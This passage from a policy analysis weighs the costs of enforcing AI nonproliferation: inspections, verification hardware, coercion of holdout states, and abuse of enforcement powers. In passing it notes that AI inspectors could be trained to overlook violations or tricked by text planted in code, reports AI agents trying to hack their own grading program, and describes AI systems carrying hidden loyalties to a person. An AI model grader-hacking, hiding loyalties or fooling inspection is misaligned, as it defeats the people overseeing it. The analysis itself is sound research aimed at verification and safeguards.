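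The restrictions could be very effective if people obeyed them. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of funding would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its usual pace, the training run that needs 32,000 chips today would fit on 16 chips after 69 years instead of seven. This is the best argument for the restrictions, since without them even a strict limit on chips might fail within a decade. But the calculation assumes that no state continues the research in secret and that AI systems do not take it over. Scher expects that AI systems may soon do most of it, and small ones are much harder to find than human researchers.

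Governments have restricted science before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous DNA experiments. Neither precedent goes as far as the draft. The biologists set their own limits, and nuclear secrecy mostly covers weapons and reactor fuel, whereas AI training methods are in textbooks and used by ordinary businesses.

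### What earlier inspections achieved

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme while the IAEA was checking only its declared material. In 1997, the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, often with 24 hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples. About 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, which is good evidence that many governments will accept intrusive inspection of a dangerous technology. But a state can stop cooperating, as Iran did in 2021 when it ceased to apply its protocol. AI inspectors would also have no equivalent of swabbing for uranium particles, one of the IAEA's best tools, because a deleted training run may leave no trace.

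The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for stronger inspections. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one. Syria is strong evidence against the explanation that the threat of inspection deters cheating. It joined in 2013, and international investigators later blamed its forces for several chemical attacks, yet nobody requested a challenge inspection. Accusing another government is diplomatically risky, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Routine inspections have a much better record. Members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

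The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, still has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. In 1995, diplomats began work on a protocol that would have added laboratory visits. The United States abandoned the talks in July 2001, objecting that visits could miss a determined cheat and expose the secrets of honest drug companies and defence laboratories.

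Like biology, AI research is hard to inspect because the equipment is widespread, companies guard their methods, and a small team can do forbidden work in an ordinary building. Large data centres are more like missile factories and nuclear plants. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years after the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took effect in 1994, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. These precedents support inspecting large data centres, but they give little reason to expect that inspectors could enforce a ban on ideas.

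### Ways to reveal less

In principle, an outside inspector can report only whether a state complies and keep everything else secret. This requires both sides to trust the inspector, which is difficult after what happened in Iraq. Several proposals would replace some of this trust with technology.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a jointly trusted data centre that the parties would build and guard together. It would work as follows:

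1. The operator's equipment computes a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data behind each computation. The code doesn't reveal the data, but the operator can't later substitute different data without the code changing.
2. The inspectors receive the codes and choose some to check.
3. The operator sends the matching data to the joint facility.
4. Computers there confirm the match, repeat the computation and test whether it followed the rules.
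5. Only the result leaves the building.

The inspectors never see the model or its training data. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree widely about verification hardware, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

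*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for a device that could produce the codes. The device would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and remove hidden signals, such as messages in the timing of data packets. The operator could check everything sent to the inspectors to confirm that it contained only codes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out through the cables, but it would not stop the computation itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk.

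AI inspectors would reveal even less if they worked in a sealed computer, could answer only yes or no, and lost their memory afterwards. If only the answer leaves the computer, a thousand inspections can leak at most a thousand bits, or 125 bytes, far too little to steal a one-terabyte model. Ensuring that the answer is right is harder. Someone could have trained the inspector to overlook certain violations, or the code it inspects could contain text that tricks it. Both countries would also have to trust the same AI system. One reason for caution is that in July 2026, AI agents tried to hack into their own grading program.

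| Method | What the inspectors learn | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted inside the chip | Result of an agreed test | Available on recent chips, but unlikely to withstand every state |
| Network devices that record codes | Codes that reveal no content | Detailed design |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Whether sampled work was honest and allowed | Proposal that needs years of development |
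| AI inspectors with erased memory | Yes or no | Speculative, though companies already use AI to review code for bugs |

If these methods work, they could greatly reduce the harm from inspecting data centres, and states might accept checks that they would refuse today. They would do much less to reduce the harm from restricting research. An AI reviewer could screen a company's code without showing it to anyone, but an interviewer has to hear the answers, and a government that bans a paper has to know what is in it.

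## Judging the coercion of countries that refuse

Inspections and chip controls work only where a government accepts them. A country that refuses can keep inspectors out, buy smuggled chips and hire researchers whose work has become illegal elsewhere. Other states may then try to force it to stop, and most of the people harmed will have had no say in their government's AI policy.

### From chip denial to air strikes

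The mildest form of pressure is to deny a holdout AI chips and access to cloud computing. This hurts the country's companies, universities and hospitals, and the foreign firms that lose its business. Denying a country vital supplies seldom leads to fighting, but it can. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Sales can resume quickly once the ban is lifted, but by then the holdout may have started its own chip industry.

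Sanctions reach beyond AI to trade, banking and travel, so they affect the whole population. The harm is hard to measure. A 1999 UNICEF survey implied that about 500,000 more young children had died in Iraq during the sanctions of the 1990s than if child mortality had kept falling as it had before. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise in child deaths, and some researchers concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the data. Few people dispute that the sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis.

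Covert sabotage can be much more precise. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 without killing anyone. An attack on an AI project could corrupt a training run or make chips overheat. But in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that victims may struggle to identify who carried out a covert attack. They might retaliate against the wrong country.

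Air strikes on a data centre kill people who work there or live nearby. Barnett and Scher say that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that even sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. The escalation ratings below are rough judgements.

| Step | Who bears the harm | Chance of escalation | Whether it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips and cloud access | The holdout's companies, universities and hospitals, and foreign sellers | Low | Yes, though a rival chip industry may remain |
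| Sanctions | The whole population, especially the poor | Low to moderate | Trade can resume, but people don't get back lost years of health care and schooling |
| Covert sabotage | The developer, and bystanders if malware spreads | Moderate | Mostly, because the developer can replace chips and restore saved copies |
| Military strikes | Workers, neighbours and soldiers, and many more people if war follows | High | No |

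### Why a refusal concerns other countries

The main argument for coercion is that a holdout endangers people outside its borders. In his work on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom imagines a technology that would let small groups cause mass destruction unless every state had safeguards. He compares a state without them to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but with a far larger risk to other countries. This would be true even if the state governed well otherwise and refused only to protect its citizens' privacy. Other countries would have good reason to complain, as they would if a neighbour's reactor had no containment building.

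This argument is strongest for loss of control, since an AI system that nobody can stop would not stay in the country that built it. But the argument applies to every state that takes the risk. The most capable models come from American companies, so by Bostrom's reasoning other countries have more reason to complain about the United States than about a small holdout with a few thousand chips. The argument also shows only that other countries may object. Whether they should use force depends on how likely the disaster is, whether force would prevent it, and what else it would cause.

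### MIRI's coalition strategy

MIRI's draft agreement would halt the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the halt could work without every country, as long as the coalition includes the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so countries outside the coalition could hardly produce their own. Their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

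The coalition would start with inducements. Members could use its supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less towards the costs. Countries that stayed out would face increasing pressure:

1. The coalition would refuse them AI chips, chipmaking equipment and some raw materials, and ban imports of their AI services.
2. If a country had many chips and still refused to join, members could add trade restrictions, wider sanctions and visa bans.
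3. Members would apply their research bans to their own citizens anywhere in the world, so researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.
4. Anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of their hardware. In extreme cases the coalition would destroy it.

The last step applies to members that break the rules as well as to non-members.

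*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would permit "protective actions", including military attacks on AI hardware, as a last resort. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

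These limits are weaker than they look. Any single member could attack, and the treaty's council would review the attack only afterwards. Non-members would not have promised anything about retaliation. The draft also treats anyone who trains a model above the treaty's limit without permission as trying to build superintelligence. A country that refused to join and trained a large medical model could therefore become a target, whatever its intentions.

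Leaving would be hard too. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack after leaving.

The strategy looks most workable against small countries, which depend on trade with the coalition and have few chips. The team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. If China or the United States refused, the coalition could not cut off its chips and would have to confront a nuclear power.

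### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues start with the case in which the great powers have no agreement. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Because each state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

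Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would behave this way by default, and their proposals aim to make the standoff less dangerous. States would tell one another which projects they would attack and in what order they would escalate. They would not harden data centres against sabotage, and they would develop inspections so they need not rely on spies. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says the aim is to prevent a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to America's efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

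One difficulty is knowing when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres can mislead, because progress also comes from better algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior US officials in January 2025. A state could miss a breakthrough in the same way, or attack by mistake after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service.

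Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if secret projects are rare. Suppose a rival runs a secret project in 2% of years. Spies detect 80% of these projects but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Over 1,000 years there would be 16 true alarms and 49 false ones. If every alarm led to a strike, about three-quarters of the strikes would hit a country that had no secret project.

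Critics also doubt that states can draw a clear line for when to sabotage. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that developers automate research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses this line, and a foreign government might notice too late. MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has.

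Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. Their cyber example is not a very close parallel, though, because a company could approach the line for automated research just by improving its programming tools, whereas nobody shuts down a country's power grid by accident.

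The most serious criticism is that strikes may escalate. MIRI argues that sabotage only delays a project, because developers can restore an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, even unrestricted cyberattacks and missile strikes did not stop AI development. A state trying to deter a determined rival would therefore have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely. Arnold adds that each side may attack early because it expects the other to do so.

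Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports this, finding that both deterrence and a race make escalation more likely. But deterrence works peacefully only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will probably not let a state disarm a nuclear rival. If so, states have much less reason to attack each other's projects than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. Mueller would reply that leaders act on what they believe, so they could still strike if they mistakenly feared losing their nuclear deterrent.

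### What coercion achieved in Iraq and Iran

Both MAIM's defenders and MIRI cite efforts to stop nuclear programmes as a model. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Supporters of the raid say it kept Saddam Hussein from having a nuclear weapon by the 1991 Gulf War. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had not yet committed to building a bomb, and that the raid led it to start a secret weapons programme. According to figures that critics often cite, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq also switched to enriching uranium at hidden sites, which inspectors found after the war.

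The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a response to a false alarm, since Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme to delay. About 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died, and the United States spent around $800 billion directly on the war. Analysts disagree about how the war affected other countries. Its supporters count Libya's decision to give up its secret nuclear programme that December as a success, but Libya had been negotiating for years to end its isolation. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, as the invasion approached, and tested a bomb in 2006.

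Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025. Around 1,000 people died in Iran and about 30 in Israel. In an early assessment, US intelligence estimated that the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Inspectors also lost much of their access because of the war. On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was 17 months later.

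The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. According to The New York Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026), the war had killed more than 3,000 Iranians, about 3,700 people in Lebanon, 26 Israelis and 13 American service members by mid-June. One US missile strike destroyed a school and killed at least 175 people, Iranian officials said. The Pentagon had spent about $29 billion by May, and Moody's Analytics estimated the total cost to American taxpayers and consumers at $132 billion or more. According to Hussain's *Iran survived 3 months of war. Can it survive the aftermath?* (2026), the war caused $270 billion in damage in Iran and pushed 4 million Iranians into poverty.

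A preliminary peace deal in June did not settle the conflict. In late August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described a war continuing without negotiations. In November, Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening to attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Since June 2025, the agency has been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

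| Case | Delay gained | Deaths | Money | Target's later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed, possibly years | 11 | Small | Began a larger, secret programme |
| Iraq, 2003 | None | Well over 100,000 | About $800 billion in direct US spending | Invaders overthrew the government |
| Iran, June 2025 | A few months to two years | About 1,000 | Several billion dollars for Israel alone | Kept inspectors out of bombed sites |
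| Iran, 2026 (costs to mid-June) | Unclear | Over 6,700, including Lebanon | At least $132 billion for Americans, $270 billion in damage to Iran | Still refused inspections in November |

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but experts quoted in Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), a Hebrew-language report from August, warned that Iran could still build a bomb in less than a year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Was It Worth It?*, the historian Max Boot judged that the war was not worth it, partly because the June deal offered Iran sanctions relief before it had accepted any nuclear limits. Enforcing nonproliferation accounts for only part of the war's harm, since the 2026 attacks also targeted missile sites, airfields and military commanders.

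Bombing an AI project might gain even less time. Iran's uranium could survive the loss of its enrichment plants because it is compact and movable, and model weights are even easier to preserve. A state that expected an attack could keep copies on disks in several cities. Strikes would delay a project most if it still needed a long training run in one very large building.

### Unequal rules and reasons to hide

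The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. The rules of MIRI's proposed coalition are fairer, because its limits on training would bind the United States and China too. But these two countries would lead the coalition and host most of its chips. A country that joined would depend on them for computing, and one that stayed out would lose much more than the ability to build superintelligence.

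Under the treaty draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, members could not sell advanced chips to non-members without authorisation, even chips not meant for AI. The definition of "advanced" covers manufacturing methods introduced around 2011, so it includes the processors in most phones and laptops. The treaty's agency could approve such sales, but that authority would give it power over a non-member's whole economy. A hospital might be unable to buy a new scanner because its government had refused to admit inspectors. Offering non-members supervised access to medical and scientific AI would reduce this harm, but would also weaken their reason to join.

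Threats also give governments a reason to hide their facilities or arm themselves, as Iraq did after 1981. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over another Iranian site, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. A country that feared attacks on its data centres could likewise divide its chips among small sites or move them to military bases. It might also seek nuclear weapons as a deterrent, in which case enforcing AI nonproliferation would encourage nuclear proliferation.

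### Estimating the risk of war

A risk analysis can include the danger of war by multiplying the chance that states have to carry out a threat by the chance that this escalates and by the loss if it does. No one has reliable values for either chance, so the figures below only illustrate the method.

| Holdout | Chance of having to strike | Chance that a strike escalates | Deaths if it does | Expected deaths |
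|---|---|---|---|---|
| State without nuclear weapons | 10% | 20% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| The same state, facing a more credible threat | 2% | 20% | 50,000 | 200 |
| Nuclear power | 2% | 10% | 100 million | 200,000 |
| The same power, facing a more credible threat | 0.2% | 10% | 100 million | 20,000 |

Deaths from a strike that does not escalate add to this. If the strike itself kills 1,000 people, a 10% chance of a strike means another 100 expected deaths. The harm from sanctions needs to be counted separately, because it occurs whether or not anyone fights.

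The table shows why defenders of coercion emphasise credibility. Holdouts that believe a threat may give in before anyone has to carry it out. South Korea and Taiwan both abandoned nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure in the 1970s and 1980s, without any use of force. Successes like these attract little attention, so looking only at wars makes coercion seem worse than it is. But both countries relied on the United States for protection, which a hostile state does not. After being bombed in June 2025, Iran had no reason to doubt that its enemies would strike, yet it still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

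Credibility can also change the chance of escalation. When most countries give in to a threat, those that still refuse are the most determined, or the most afraid of what will happen if they disarm. They are also more likely to fight back. In the last row, if the chance of escalation rose from 10% to 50%, expected deaths would rise from 20,000 to 100,000. This is still half the figure for the less credible threat, but a much smaller improvement than at 10%.

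Only the war risk that coercion adds should count against it. Suppose an unrestrained race carries a 1% chance of nuclear war. If coercion lowers this to 0.6% but adds 0.2% through strikes that escalate, the total risk falls to 0.8%. If it lowers the risk from the race only to 0.9%, the same added 0.2% raises the total to 1.1%. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect assume the first case, and their critics the second.

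The benefit of coercion also varies with the target. A small country without advanced chips is relatively safe to threaten, but it could do little frontier training, so stopping it removes little risk. A nuclear power with millions of chips could add a great deal of risk, but threatening it is the most dangerous option. Sanctions and strikes are therefore easiest to justify against a country that has enough chips to train a dangerous model but has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it.

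## Estimating abuse and concentration of power

No AI nonproliferation regime has lasted long enough to show how often an enforcer would use its powers against its own companies and critics, so estimates have to draw on related cases, such as surveillance databases, export controls and coups. The abuses range from an official looking up an ex-partner in a customer register, which harms one person, to a leader using AI to become impossible to remove from power, which harms everyone under their rule.

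### Reusing data for other purposes

Enforcement creates records of who owns chips, who rents them and what researchers are working on, and other parts of government may want these records. Singapore launched a Covid contact-tracing app in 2020 and promised to use the data only for tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

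The FBI's use of Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a much larger case. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, so the database also contains messages that Americans exchanged with them. FBI staff may search it for an American only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In April 2022, the secret court that oversees the programme described more than 278,000 improper searches in 2020 and early 2021. FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

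The analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found a sufficient link for only eight of the search terms. The FBI blamed many of the violations on staff misunderstanding the rule and on software that included the database in searches by default. In 2021 and 2022, the bureau changed the default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 119,000 the following year. One cyberattack investigation accounted for nearly 2 million of the earlier total, so not all of the fall was due to the changes.

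The case is strong evidence that staff will routinely misuse a security database if it is easy to search, and that the people they look up will include protesters and political donors. It is not evidence of a plan to hold on to power, since most of the violations seem to have been careless. Fairly mundane technical changes prevented many of them.

### Granting permission as a favour

If companies need approval to release a model, officials can approve their friends' models and delay their opponents'. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable American models and ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*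 (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

The government cited national security. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the concern was a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on 30 June, 18 days after the order, that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls.

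On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Approval for a general release came by 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. In October, his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

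These events show that a government can take a leading AI product off the market within a day, without a published standard, but they don't show why this one did. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it is hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of Anthropic. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The limits on OpenAI and the early end of the controls are some evidence that the government wasn't acting on a grudge. However, Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request and may have agreed to it because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

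### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The suspicion of a grudge comes from an earlier dispute. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

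In a four-page memorandum giving the government's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation, and that its refusal to accept all lawful uses had increased the risk. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press.

Two federal courts reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had it. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March,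 a day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

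The Pentagon also has a reasonable argument about power. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic is unelected, and a company that can decide how an army uses its weapons also has a worrying amount of power.

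The designation is good evidence of how broadly officials can apply security powers, although it was not an act of nonproliferation and the public could still use Claude. Congress passed the law at issue in Lin's court to deal with adversaries who sabotage equipment, and Hegseth applied it to an American company that had openly refused two uses of its product. An authority that licensed models or chips would not need to go beyond the purpose of its powers in this way, because refusing permission would be part of its normal role.

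### Keeping the capability for the enforcer

An enforcer may be reluctant to give up AI that it forbids to others. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, while the Pentagon was defending its designation of the company in court. Much of the planned work was defensive, such as securing critical software, so this is not evidence of abuse. But it suggests that a government that values a model will find a way to keep using it.

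The danger grows the longer the enforcer is the only one with the capability. Open-weight models have recently followed closed ones within a few months, so an official with privileged access has only a short advantage, but effective enforcement lengthens it. A two-year delay gives hospitals and software companies more time to prepare, but during that time no one else can match the capabilities of whoever controls the restricted models. This is one reason to let courts, legislatures and independent researchers use the models during the delay, even though each additional user makes theft slightly more likely.

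### Emergency powers and AI-enabled coups

A government would probably introduce the strictest enforcement as an emergency measure after an attack or a serious accident. Lührmann and Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. The crises themselves may explain part of the difference, because a war or an economic collapse can damage a democracy whatever powers its leader takes.

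*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could help a leader turn such powers into permanent rule. So far, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who run the ministries. These people can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. If AI systems can do their work, a small group may no longer need them.

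The paper identifies three conditions that make this more likely:

- Leaders replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally, instead of to the law.
- Someone builds secret loyalties into AI systems, which then appear to serve an institution while working for that person. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people have exclusive access to the AI that is most useful for planning a coup, designing weapons or hacking into military systems.

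The paper considers seizures of power by company executives as well as by heads of state and military officials. It also considers gradual takeovers, in which an elected leader stays in office and removes checks on their power one at a time.

Enforcement could help bring about all three conditions. Suppose that after an AI-assisted attack, a legislature lets the president suspend any company's chips for 90 days. If people staffed the agency, an order to suspend opposition newspapers' chips might leak within hours. If AI systems process the suspensions, perhaps only the president's office will know why those newspapers were chosen. Secrecy rules meant to protect dangerous research would also make it harder for outsiders to test the systems for hidden loyalties. By the time the legislature votes on renewing the power, the president may have better AI than anyone who wants to end it.

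The paper argues about what AI could make possible and doesn't estimate how often it would happen. Soldiers and officials still do most of the work that a coup would require. The Pentagon dispute is relevant because mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are the uses that would most reduce a leader's dependence on other people. The Pentagon's request for all lawful uses does not prove that it planned either, and a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard if the government can switch suppliers.

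### Estimating how often limited abuse occurs

Limited abuse is common enough to estimate as a rate. The surveillance court noted in 2023 that roughly 98% of the FBI's Section 702 searches now followed the rules. If an AI enforcement agency searched cloud customers' records 100,000 times a year at the same compliance rate, about 2,000 searches a year would be improper, or 20,000 over ten years. An analyst can multiply this number by the average harm of an improper search. The harm is small for most people but severe for the few who lose a job or go to prison.

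Misuse of power against a whole company is rarer and harder to estimate. A court found one case in 2026 of the US government unlawfully punishing an AI developer. One event in one year is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The count is also uncertain because some events are ambiguous. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the June export controls were punitive could count them as 0.3 of a case, and someone persuaded by the D.C. Circuit could count the Pentagon's designation as less than one.

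The harm from each case is also uncertain. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Those losses don't include any harm to other companies that gave in to avoid the same treatment.

### Estimating the chance of lasting capture

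There has never been a permanent worldwide regime, so analysts can look at less extreme events, but the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Powell and Thyne, in a widely used dataset, counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. With about 140 countries in an average year, that is a 2.7% chance of a successful coup per country per year, or 24% over ten years.

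This figure can't reasonably be applied to the United States, because most of the coups took place in poor countries with weak institutions. The political scientist Adam Przeworski looked at democracies with incomes above Argentina's 1975 level. Between 1951 and 1990, there were 32 of them, with a combined 736 years of democracy, and none collapsed. That record is still compatible with a risk of collapse of up to about 4% over ten years. It also may not hold if AI removes the dependence on soldiers and officials that protected these democracies. Gradual erosion can happen in fairly rich countries too. More recently, the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy.

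Expert judgement does not narrow the range much. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly, this is about 0.05% per decade. But if half of the risk falls in the fifty years when AI first becomes powerful enough to support such a regime, the risk in those years is about 0.5% per decade. Caplan regarded movement towards world government as especially dangerous, because a totalitarian state with no free neighbours has fewer reasons to change. Surveys mostly ask about concern, which does not imply a particular probability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), about 73% of AI researchers thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

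Breaking the danger into steps is more useful because it lets people who disagree see which steps they disagree about. The figures below are illustrative and cover ten years of enforcement by a democracy.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government turns authoritarian | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| If so, enforcement powers are what allows it to take full control | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| If so, nobody can reverse the outcome | 5% | 20% | 50% |
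| All three | 0.0005% | 0.03% | 1% |

The highest result is 2,000 times the lowest. This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because an analyst is unlikely to err in the same direction on every step. If the errors are independent and each row gives a 90% range, the combined 90% range runs from about 0.002% to 0.2%, a factor of roughly 80. But someone who trusts governments too much will probably underestimate all three steps, so the true uncertainty lies between these two ranges.

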